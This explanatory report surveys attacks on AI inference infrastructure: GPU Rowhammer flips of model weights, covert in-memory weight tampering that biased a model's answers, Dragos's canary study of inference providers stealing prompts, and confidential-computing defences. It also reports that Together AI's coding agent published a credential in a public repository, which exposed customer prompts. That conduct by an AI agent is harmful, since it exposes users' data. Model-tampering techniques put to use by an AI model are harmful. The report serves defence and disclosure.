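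*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. Its threat model assumes that attacker and victim take turns on the GPU and have data in the same memory bank, and that error correction is off. The memory refreshed every row within about 22 ms, and a bank needs about 45 ns between row openings, which allows roughly 490,000 openings per refresh cycle. A single thread reached only about 100,000, but many threads running in parallel came close to the maximum.

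The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker hammers rows in its own memory and notes which bits flip.
2. It arranges for the victim's weights to land on those weak spots.
3. It hammers the neighbouring rows again.

The researchers found only eight flips across the four banks they tested, but one flip in the right place can be enough. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format in which

weight = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024),

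where e is a five-bit exponent and f a ten-bit fraction. For a weight between −1 and 1, e is below 15 and its top bit is 0. Flipping that bit adds 16 to e and multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps everything it is added to. In the experiments, a single flip reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by between 56% and 80%.

Those models, which include AlexNet and ResNet50, are much smaller than today's language models, and the result doesn't show that one flip would do the same to a large one. An operator could also easily detect such a large drop in accuracy by regularly running a few test inputs with known answers, and could then reload the weights.

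### Taking over the machine

Attacks published in 2026 flip bits in the GPU's page tables instead of in the weights. A changed entry can point the attacker's program at someone else's memory. If that memory holds page tables, the attacker can rewrite them and reach all of the GPU's memory, including other customers' prompts and weights.

Two of these attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, then reached the host computer's memory, but only with the IOMMU switched off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access. It is off in default BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). A third attack, GPUBreach, took over the host even with the IOMMU on. Its developers, quoted in SecHub's *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*, also extracted language-model weights.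 They reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0% without altering its weights, by changing one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library.

NVIDIA recommended error-correcting code (ECC) as a defence. ECC stores extra bits alongside the data and, on these cards, appears to work on blocks of 16 bytes. It repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but if three flip, it may set the block to a wrong value without reporting an error.

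This was enough as long as flips were rare. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the Toronto group behind GPUHammer, overcame that limit. Earlier attacks spent much of their time opening decoy rows to divert a built-in defence that refreshes the neighbours of frequently opened rows. The group discovered that this defence acted only about once every 72 refresh intervals, and that the GPU was merging some repeated requests into one. By spending less time on decoys and preventing the merging, they opened the rows used to cause flips up to 6.6 times as often as in the original attack.

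| Attack | Card | Bit flips per GB, ECC off | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Ruined accuracy |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 | Host takeover with IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | Host takeover with IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | Host takeover with IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 | Crashes and privilege escalation with ECC on |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 | Double and triple flips in one block |

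More flips defeat ECC because several are more likely to land in the same block. If n flips land at random among N blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about n²/2N, and with three about n³/6N². A thousandfold increase in flips therefore produces about a million times as many double flips. GPUHammer's eight flips fell among 33.6 million blocks, so the chance of a double flip was about one in a million. On the A5000, GPUThor produced about 94,000 flips among 16.8 million blocks. The formulas predict 266 double flips and 0.5 triple flips, and the researchers observed 306 and 2.

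With ECC on, the A6000 suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. For the A5000, Lin and colleagues estimate one error every 20 minutes, so an attacker who could return after each reset might keep the card offline about half the time. The card also permanently retires each affected row, and nine such errors in one bank mark it as defective.

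ECC did not stop privilege escalation either. The GPU takes about 10 ms to shut down after detecting a double bit flip, and during that time the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table. The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA and the major cloud providers in April 2026, and NVIDIA planned to publish a security notice on 25 August.

The more dependable fix is to keep different customers' data out of the same memory bank, by using MIG or renting out whole GPUs. NVIDIA doesn't offer MIG on any of the four cards in the GPUThor study. The memory type also matters. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 and found most vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7. The A100 and H100, which companies use for large models, have high-bandwidth memory (HBM). None of the attacks above flipped bits in HBM, but it may not be immune.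 Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in an older version began to flip after around 20,000 openings.

### Escaping from a container

In July 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to a GPU. When a container starts, the toolkit runs helper programs on the host with administrator rights. One of these helpers accepted settings from the container's image, which the customer writes. A customer could use a setting to make the helper load code from that image and run it as administrator on the host.

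Wiz defined its malicious image in only three lines. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. It affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8. Operators who couldn't update at once could switch off the helper. Wiz had already reported another escape through the same toolkit in September 2024, so more flaws of this kind would not be surprising.

A successful escape moves the attacker from level 2 to level 3, with access to the prompts, weights and outputs of every customer on the host. For a cloud that puts unrelated customers' containers on one host, an escape is a more practical threat than Rowhammer. It works with any type of memory and without hours of hammering, even if each customer has a separate GPU or MIG partition. However, a software update fixes the flaw, while vulnerable memory chips remain a risk until someone replaces the card.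 A cloud can also limit the damage from the next flaw by putting each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine.

### What the large clouds rent out

At the largest clouds (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), the most common GPU machines attach one or more whole GPUs to one customer's virtual machine. Another customer cannot use Rowhammer on that memory, and an attacker who escapes from a container reaches only the virtual machine they already rent. InfoQ (2026) therefore overstates the danger for these machines when it describes GPUs in AI and cloud computing as frequently shared between users and calls clusters with several customers a high-risk target for Rowhammer.

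Lin and colleagues give Google's Kubernetes service as an example of time-slicing. The service lets containers take turns on a GPU, but those containers run in a cluster that belongs to one Google customer. If that customer is a hosting company, the containers may still belong to strangers, much as a relay can mix its clients' prompts in one cache.

Microsoft and Amazon also sell fractions of a GPU. Microsoft introduced virtual machines with as little as a sixth of an NVIDIA A10 in 2022, and Amazon followed in 2025 with an eighth of an L4. Both cards use GDDR6 and neither supports MIG. None of the flip counts above come from an A10 or an L4, so it is unclear how vulnerable these products are. They are also too small for most language models. An eighth of an L4 has 3 GB of memory, while a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 GB at two bytes per weight.

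The risk therefore mostly affects customers of smaller clouds that rent out containers, and of services that let users run their own code on shared GPUs. An ordinary API customer cannot run code on the GPU and stays at level 1. Dedicated deployments, which Zhou and colleagues describe as common in finance, healthcare and government, avoid most of the problem if the provider assigns whole machines.

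Some protections are also outside the customer's control. The A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards in the GPUThor study were rented from a cloud provider that gave customers no option to turn on ECC. Amazon and Google let customers turn ECC off, which frees memory and can speed up the card.

### Changing the weights after the checks

Even a customer with a server to themselves shares it, in a sense, with small computers inside it. One is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators restart and update the server remotely, even when it is switched off. Many AI servers also have a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system.

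In October 2026, the firmware-security company Eclypsium showed that from there an attacker could remotely alter the weights of a model loaded on an NVIDIA platform. NVIDIA took part in the work, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the altered model gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second test, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it.

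Checking a model file's hash against the published one confirms that a server loads the right weights, but a "sufficiently privileged component" can still change them in memory, according to the report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). Such an attack could also be much harder to notice than GPUHammer's random damage. If a change affects only answers about Taiwan, a statistical audit that uses general prompts may miss it. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, describes a similar example from the report, in which a subtle change makes a model more likely to write insecure code.

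The demonstration required much more access than a co-tenant normally has. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of CNN's reporting, the attacker must already control the DPU or the BMC, and certain security settings must be off. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change the host's memory. This is level 3 on the access scale. 何 reports that NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Eclypsium sells firmware protection, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the risk, but two independent hardware-security experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible.

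A tenant in a container or virtual machine should not be able to reach the DPU or BMC without first escaping to the host, and from there it could often change the weights directly. An attacker might still prefer to target the DPU or BMC because security software on the host cannot monitor them, and because compromised firmware can survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

Researchers have found weaknesses in both BMCs and DPUs. NVIDIA's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and built nine working exploits, according to *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. In a conference talk, Lyakhov, a researcher at Eclypsium, presented a way to bypass the start-up checks on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and then attack the host's memory from the DPU.

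The tenant with the best chance rents a bare-metal server, which has no hypervisor between the customer's operating system and the hardware. In 2019, Eclypsium rented such a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the BMC's firmware and returned the server. When the researchers rented the same server again, their change was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling the BMC firmware before passing a server to the next customer. To repeat the October 2026 attack on that next customer, a tenant would need a provider that skips this step and leaves the memory protections off.

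## The 2026 Dragos test of who reads customers' prompts

A prompt may pass through several companies on its way to a GPU, and each can read it without attacking anything. On 19 November 2026, the industrial-cybersecurity company Dragos published a test of what happens to prompts along the way. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how two million prompts containing traceable secrets led the researchers to discover three break-ins and companies that ignored privacy settings.

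The inference provider or its cloud provider owns the hardware, though in the cheaper part of the market a private individual sometimes does. Most customers trust every company their prompts pass through, including some they have never heard of. Their threat model therefore leaves out dishonest intermediaries and break-ins, both of which Dragos's test covered. The threat is only to the secrecy of prompts and outputs.

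### The route from an app to a GPU

An aggregator, such as OpenRouter, relays a customer's request to a model provider. OpenRouter offers more than 600 models from more than 80 providers and picks a provider by price, speed or quality, according to *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026). That provider may run the model itself or pass the request on again.

Each company on the route decrypts the request before passing it on. Each can therefore see the entire prompt and response (anoni.net community, 2026, *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*).

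| Link | What it does | What it can read | What the app's user usually knows about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App developer | Assembles the prompt | Everything, including its own standing instructions | Its name |
| Aggregator | Chooses a provider and bills for the request | The whole prompt and response | Little, though the developer chose it |
| Reseller | Sells on access to a model | The whole prompt and response | Nothing |
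| Inference provider | Runs the model | The prompt, response and KV cache | Little, though the developer can often choose it |
| Cloud provider | Owns the rented server | The same, by reading memory, unless a TEE prevents it | Nothing |

An aggregator has only level 1 access to the machine that runs the model, but it needs no more than that to read its customers' text, because they send the text to it.

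Even an app with one known supplier adds another company that handles users' prompts. People who use Notion AI, the assistant in the Notion workspace app, might never have heard of the inference provider Fireworks AI. In November 2026, Fireworks disclosed a security incident that exposed some Notion AI chats, according to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

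Resellers are the hardest link to trace. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into sellers, mostly in China, who pool API keys and offer model access at a discount. Some abuse free trials or route requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots, and others pay with stolen cards. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes other middlemen, including account farms, identity brokers and model routers. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that the security firm Team Cymru found more than 10,000 proxy servers hiding malicious AI activity that came from China. That number gives some idea of the size of the relay business, but not of how many ordinary customers use such servers.

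### How a planted secret identifies a leaked prompt

The researchers used canary tokens, secrets that serve no purpose except to reveal that someone has read them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists AWS keys, hostnames, URLs and passwords among the bait. AWS is Amazon's cloud, and the keys opened real but empty accounts that recorded every action. The test worked like this:

1. The researchers created a secret and put it in exactly one prompt.
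2. They recorded which model, router and privacy setting that prompt used, and sent it.
3. They watched for anyone who opened the URL or tried the credential.
4. When someone did, they looked up the secret and found the prompt it came from.

Nobody could plausibly guess such a secret, so its use is good evidence that a person or program extracted it from the prompt. But the type of use matters, because a security scanner may open every link it finds without anyone reading the text. Trying an AWS key and then searching the account for more passwords is much harder to explain innocently.

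The secret identifies the prompt but not the company that leaked it. To map the route, the researchers built what Moore calls "something like traceroute for AI inference", after the standard tool that lists the machines between two points on the internet. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes its two parts. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time of the fetch. The researchers also sent slightly malformed requests. Each router wrapped its own error message around the one from the next hop, which exposed the route.

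They traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system they could not identify. They also caught one seller adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. The added tokens are an integrity problem as well as a privacy one, because the model answers a different prompt from the one the customer sent.

### Break-ins at three providers

Attackers had access to at least three inference providers, and none knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in was in mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the fullest account of the largest break-in. During a few short windows in late October, Dragos sent one provider about 200 AWS keys, each in its own request. The attacker stole every request sent in those windows.

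Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived rather than from the software that runs the model. The inference is reasonable, but the provider is unnamed and nobody has publicly confirmed the cause.

The attacker tested some keys within hours, looked for stored files and passwords, and tried to create new users to keep access. This produced tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Secrets from two of the providers turned up on the same rented server, so one attacker appears to have broken into both, though a compromised system that both providers used could also explain this.

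In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests were sent with the zero data retention (ZDR) setting, a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after answering. Dragos is almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests, because the providers handled those requests alongside the bait.

### Marketplace sellers who kept request logs

Dragos found that sellers on an online inference marketplace could also read customers' prompts. Sellers listed models at the lowest prices, and requests went to the cheapest seller. A seller who turned on the ordinary request log could read and keep every prompt they received. According to the summary that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Privacy Violations in LLMs*, sellers could do this without exploiting a vulnerability or bypassing the platform's controls.

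These sellers looked like individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac on home broadband in France, took passwords from two prompts, tried to log in with them by hand, and then tried several AWS keys.

One of those keys had arrived through a router that was secretly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace, so a customer's prompts could end up there even if the customer avoided the marketplace. The router's operator told Dragos it had stopped the forwarding. Dragos did not name the marketplace or connect it to OpenRouter.

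### Links opened despite privacy settings

The third group of leaks involved a Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos's write-up did not name. Between July and October, its systems opened links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR or "no data collection". Prompts sent to US hosting companies that resell the laboratory's models led to the same activity, so buying from an American company did not keep the text in the United States.

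On 26 November, Reuters reported that Dragos had identified MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, as the company that exposed data despite such requests (relayed in The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning*, 2026). MiniMax closely matches the description of the unnamed laboratory. According to 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, OpenRouter had already emailed its users about MiniMax, warning that third parties might have read prompts and outputs because someone had opened test links 40 to 130 hours after the researchers sent them. The email advised users to replace their keys.

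MiniMax gave a more limited explanation on 24 November, saying that its security monitoring had extracted URLs from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically opened some of them, including URLs from ZDR requests. MiniMax maintains that it recorded only URLs and IP addresses, and that it found no sign of prompts or responses reaching third parties in the requests it checked. It has switched off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the URLs from its logs.

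MiniMax and the researchers differ on who opened the links. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) describes the readers as unidentified, while MiniMax attributes the activity to its own software. An automatic scanner working through a log would explain the large share of opened links and the delay of several days. It explains less well why a program on another cloud later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts. This happened only with MiniMax's models.

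The researchers' most striking example is also less conclusive than it seems. Twenty-four days after they sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, and inferred that the person who posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. A log of URLs would have been enough to find the rest, though that would still mean someone had kept the full link for more than three weeks. The people in the chat may have been employees investigating Dragos's complaint.

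Like Chinese companies, one large US provider returned to old links. It was still visiting a test link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

### How the companies responded

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-data-retention (ZDR) eligibility from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). It also notified customers who might be affected. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that some of the 125 endpoints lost eligibility only as a precaution. OpenRouter had not named the removed providers by 1 December, and they may not be the three that Dragos found had been breached.

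OpenRouter also stressed that the findings showed no breach of its systems, and nothing in the published results contradicts this. But customers had used its ZDR setting to choose providers, and the setting relied on promises that some providers were breaking. OpenRouter is now adapting the canary tests to run continuously, checking whether providers forward requests, and requiring validation before it restores an endpoint's eligibility.

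Together AI, a US inference provider, disclosed on 21 November that its AI coding agent had published a credential in a public code repository. The credential gave access to a private store of customer prompts, which Together had collected from requests to three models for software testing. Most of the prompts dated from four days between 24 June and 14 July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an outsider downloaded them, along with five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted in them. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts.

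Together's prompts leaked from a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In the late October leak that Dragos inferred, an attacker instead copied requests as they arrived. Dragos has not named the three breached providers, so it is unclear whether Together is one of them.

Novita, another inference provider, published a privacy notice about MiniMax requests on its platform. OpenRouter's list of provider announcements includes that notice, Together's disclosure and a preliminary report from Phala, whose break-in a later section covers. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, gave the most cautious advice. It told users of three of those models on its platform to treat every secret in their prompts to those models as exposed.

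### What the test cannot measure

A canary reveals a reader only if that reader uses it. Suppose a company copies a share c of the test prompts, and someone uses the bait from a share u of those copies. The researchers then see activity from a share

observed = c × u.

Since u can't exceed 1, c is at least the observed share. The laboratory's systems opened the links in half of the prompts, so they must have extracted links from at least that half, and possibly from all of the prompts. But if a company stores every prompt to train a model and never uses the links or keys, u is zero and the test detects nothing. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a provider keeps its promises.

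The test also can't establish what share of ordinary traffic leaked, because Dragos chose the services, models and routes. It also filled its prompts with credentials, which may have attracted thieves who search stolen text for keys. Schneier introduces the study by saying that language models "regularly violate privacy". The results support that claim for the laboratory whose systems opened most of the links, but they don't show how often violations occur across the industry.

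Finding the company responsible takes further comparisons. If links leak from one laboratory's models through several unrelated hosts, the laboratory is the likely source. If one host leaks only when requests come through a particular router, the router is the suspect. This reasoning is unreliable for the several hundred routes that contained an unidentified system.

### What zero data retention can and cannot do

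Customers use the ZDR setting to tell an aggregator which providers to use, or a provider how to treat a request. It doesn't encrypt the prompt or prevent anyone from copying it. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, calls ZDR "a promise, not a control". McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, but the description is accurate.

The promise also binds only the company that makes it, and if that company forwards the request, the next one may have different rules. Rašić argues that the OpenRouter affair resulted from providers breaking their promises and was "no security breach". This explanation fits the opened links much better than the thefts, in which the providers were themselves victims.

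"A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore says in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). The provider's promises don't bind an intruder in its systems, who can copy a prompt as it arrives, even if the provider deletes it a second later.

ZDR limits the damage from a break-in if the provider honours it. An intruder with full access can take every prompt sent during the intrusion, plus any the provider still holds from before it. With 30-day retention, a week of access exposes 37 days of prompts, compared with seven under ZDR. If Together had not stored its test samples, the leaked credential would have given access only to an empty repository.

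OpenRouter customers can restrict each request to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints, or exclude providers that may store data. Opting out of training is weaker, because it still allows providers that keep prompts for other reasons. Dragos also recommends choosing the upstream provider directly, avoiding reseller marketplaces and planting one's own canaries. Only running the model locally keeps prompts off other companies' servers. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos considers local inference worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

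### Umbra and the stranger's Mac

Umbra is a service that sends prompts to models on other people's Macs. Its *Threat model* assumes that the provider owns the Mac, has administrator rights and physical possession, and may be actively hostile to the customer's privacy. Such a provider is much like the seller in France and has level 4 access on the access scale. The models' weights are public, so Umbra needs to protect only the prompt, the output and the evidence of which model ran.

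The customer trusts Apple and Umbra's coordinator, a server that routes requests, counts usage and checks the Macs from inside an attested CVM. On the Mac, Umbra relies on several defences:

- The model runs inside Umbra's own program, with no local network connection for the owner to intercept.
- Apple's operating-system protections stop other programs, even those with administrator rights, from attaching a debugger and reading the program's memory.
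- The program keeps prompts only in memory and overwrites them after each request.
- The coordinator repeats its checks every five minutes, and a published hash identifies the correct model file.

How much of this Umbra can enforce depends on the trust level that the customer requests.

| Trust level | What Umbra checks | What a hostile owner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The provider's account and the model catalogue | Read and store every prompt |
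| Hardware | Also that this is a genuine Mac with the required security settings | Apparently, run a modified program that stores prompts |
| Code-attested | Also that the Mac is running the audited program | Exploit an unpatched flaw in the operating system, or probe the memory |

At the standard level, "we do not log prompts" is the same kind of promise as ZDR. Only the code-attested level ties that promise to a particular program. That level would probably have stopped the French seller, who appears to have simply read a log and typed in passwords.

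On Umbra's Macs, unlike in a CVM, the host's operating system enforces the protection, so its kernel has to be trustworthy even though the attacker owns the machine. Umbra's threat model excludes unpatched kernel flaws, flaws in Apple's security chip, theft of Apple's attestation keys and destructive probing of the memory. These openly stated exclusions cover some of the most useful attacks for a determined owner, who can delay an update, wait for someone to publish a flaw and try it in private.

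## GPU confidential computing and attackers who can touch the server

Umbra's users have to trust the kernel of a stranger's Mac, but customers using a cloud server with GPU confidential computing don't have to trust the host's kernel, because the processor and GPU enforce the isolation. The cloud provider owns the hardware, but the threat model treats its hypervisor and administrators (access level 3) as untrusted. Customers still have to trust the companies that make the processor and GPU. The threat model covers the secrecy and integrity of prompts, outputs and weights. It excludes denial of service, since the provider can always switch the machine off. Intel's and AMD's versions also exclude physical attacks. Attestation doesn't catch flaws in the approved software inside the TEE, or a provider that diverts a user to another machine that passes the same checks. Later sections cover both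 problems.

### How a virtual machine and a GPU form one protected environment

A GPU has its own memory and firmware, and it exchanges data with the processor over PCIe, a link that the host can interfere with. A CVM alone would therefore protect a prompt only until the CVM passed it to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode close this gap. For a hospital's prompt, the process runs roughly like this:

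1. The hypervisor loads the CVM's first software into memory. Trusted firmware hashes that software into a launch measurement, and the processor encrypts the CVM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.
2. The GPU boots into its confidential mode, which closes its memory to the host.
3. The NVIDIA driver inside the CVM opens a secure session with the GPU, and the GPU signs a report about its own state.
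4. The processor signs a statement containing the launch measurement. A verifier checks this statement and the GPU's report, and the GPU releases its session keys only if both are valid.
5. The hospital's client encrypts the prompt so that only the CVM can read it. The model owner can apply the same test before releasing the key to the weights.
6. The CVM decrypts the prompt, encrypts it again with the GPU's session key and places it in a buffer that the host can see. The GPU collects and decrypts it, and the answer returns the same way.

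The transfers in step 6 use AES-GCM, which adds a short authentication tag to each message. If the host changes even a single bit, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message. On a server with several GPUs, the GPUs also encrypt the traffic they send each other over NVLink, a separate fast link.

The verifier in step 4 needs the expected launch measurement. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's equivalent of TDX, lists an open-source tool that computes it.

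### What the host can still see or break

The host can't read the encrypted buffers, but it can see how much data passes through them and when. It can tell when requests arrive and probably estimate how long the answers are. To reduce such leaks from the GPU, NVIDIA disables fine-grained timers and most profiling tools in confidential mode.

Memory access inside the CVM is harder to hide. In the TDXRay study, researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google traced which memory locations a CVM used. AMD's security notice, *TDXRay*, says they could do this down to single cache lines, the small blocks in which a processor fetches data. If a program looks up a secret value in a table, the location of the lookup can reveal the value. Intel responds in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidance,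 and AMD considers such side channels known and out of scope. Developers of cryptographic libraries already write code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets, but doing the same for a whole language-model server, including the tokenizer, would be much harder.

Some attacks from level 3 do more than infer information from patterns. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP. When the server starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip must initialise a table that records who owns each page of memory. A malicious host changed the chip's internal routing so that the security processor's reads and writes went to a device the attacker controlled. The security processor's checks passed, but it never set up the real protections. The hypervisor could then read and modify the CVM's memory or forge attestation reports.

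*SKYFALL* presents another software attack on the same product, in which privileged software recovers a CVM's data from traces in the processor's cache. AMD assigned it CVE-2026-40671. Neither attack requires opening the server, so both fall within the threat that confidential computing is supposed to stop. A customer should at least check that the attestation shows up-to-date firmware.

### What the protection costs

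Measured overheads for inference range from under 1% to almost 40%, depending mostly on software. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found that confidential mode on NVIDIA's H100 reduced throughput by 4–8%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested the newer B200 in June 2026, running each workload with and without protection on the same server.

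| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| H100, language-model inference | 4–8% |
| One B200, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, a model with 229 billion weights | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, the same model | About 3% |
| One B200, the serving software SGLang as shipped | 35–39% |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

The arithmetic on the GPU runs at nearly full speed. The delay comes from communication, and especially from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each command took 3.45 µs without protection and 15.7 µs with it, because it has to cross an encrypted channel. Generating one token for each request in a batch can take a great many commands. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that sent about 181 per step:

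| How the program sends its commands | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs per step | 6,358 µs per step |
| Recorded in advance and sent as a unit | 2,500 µs per step | 2,589 µs per step |

The 181 commands, at about 12 µs each, account for about 2,200 µs of the 3,700 µs added in the first row, and other communication presumably explains the rest. NVIDIA's CUDA graphs feature, which records the whole step in advance, removes almost all of the added time. The 35–39% penalty had a related cause. SGLang normally prepares the next step while the GPU finishes the current one, but in confidential mode it had to wait for each new token to come back before continuing.

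Bulk encryption has a limited effect on inference speed because the model's weights stay in GPU memory once loaded and a prompt is usually a few kilobytes. The secure session with each GPU runs on a single processor core and carries about 10 GB per second, so a model with 7 billion two-byte weights would take about 1.4 seconds to load.

The slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to reduce, because encryption adds time to every byte and a larger batch sends more bytes. This is why the same model lost more throughput on eight B200s than on four, and why training, in which GPUs exchange data constantly, lost the most. An operator can reduce the loss by spreading a model over no more GPUs than it needs.

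Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama 2 models on Intel processors without a GPU. On one processor, TDX reduced throughput by 5.5–10.7%, but part of that loss came from using a virtual machine. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine, the loss was 3–7%. It rose to 12–24% on two processors, partly because the link between them encrypts all traffic.

Given these figures, speed no longer seems a good reason to reject GPU confidential computing, at least for an operator who can tune the software. The figures don't measure its security. Asad and Grunseid explicitly assume that the security guarantee holds, but an attacker at level 4 can break it.

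### Why encrypted memory leaks repeated values

The CVM's data is stored in ordinary memory modules plugged into the server's motherboard. Someone with physical access to the server can insert an interposer, a small circuit board between a module and its socket that can read or alter the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but the encryption reveals when data repeats.

Intel's method is called AES-XTS. For a 16-byte block of data P at memory address a, the processor stores

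C = E(P ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a),

where E is encryption with a secret key, T(a) is a secret value computed from the address, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. The formula contains nothing that changes from one write to the next. If a program writes the same P to the same address twice, C is the same both times. Someone watching the memory can't read P but can see that it has come back.

An attacker can use repeated ciphertexts alone to build a dictionary. Suppose a program stores a number from 0 to 15 at one address. An attacker who can get the program to process known inputs records the ciphertext for each of the 16 values, and can then identify the number from any new ciphertext at that address. The attack is easier for someone who also controls the hypervisor, because the hypervisor decides which physical memory a CVM uses and when the CVM runs.

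The processor could prevent this by including a counter that increases with each write, but storing and protecting a counter for every block takes memory and time. The older TEEs in laptop processors only had to cover a small area of memory, whereas a cloud server may have hundreds of gigabytes. The designers of the current server products left the counters out.

That choice created two weaknesses. Repeated values leak, and memory lacks freshness, which means the processor can't tell whether a ciphertext is the latest one written to an address or an old copy that somebody put back. The four main interposer attacks of 2025 and 2026 exploit one or the other.

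| Attack | Memory type | Cost of parts | What the interposer does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records ciphertext | Steals attestation keys from Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects addresses | Reads and changes SGX memory, falsifies SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records ciphertext | Steals keys from TDX and SEV-SNP |
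| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes | Reads TDX memory and forges its attestation, interferes with SEV-SNP |

SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. DDR5 is the memory in current servers, and DDR4 is its predecessor.

Battering RAM shows how an active interposer can avoid detection. When a server starts, it checks for two addresses that lead to the same memory cell, which would let one program overwrite another's data. The interposer behaves normally during this check. Flipping a switch then makes it redirect protected addresses (The Hacker News, 2025), which it does by grounding two of the address lines (Keysight, 2025). An attacker can then copy a ciphertext from a protected address and put it back later.

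### How TEE.fail forged a confidential GPU server

Earlier research estimated that equipment for monitoring server memory traffic cost around $170,000. The TEE.fail team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that captures digital signals. The analyser was too slow for DDR5 memory, so they slowed the memory down.

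Their most valuable target was the key that signs attestations. Intel's attestation uses a signature scheme called ECDSA. To sign a message with hash h, the signer picks a one-time random number k, derives a public value r from it, and computes

s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n),

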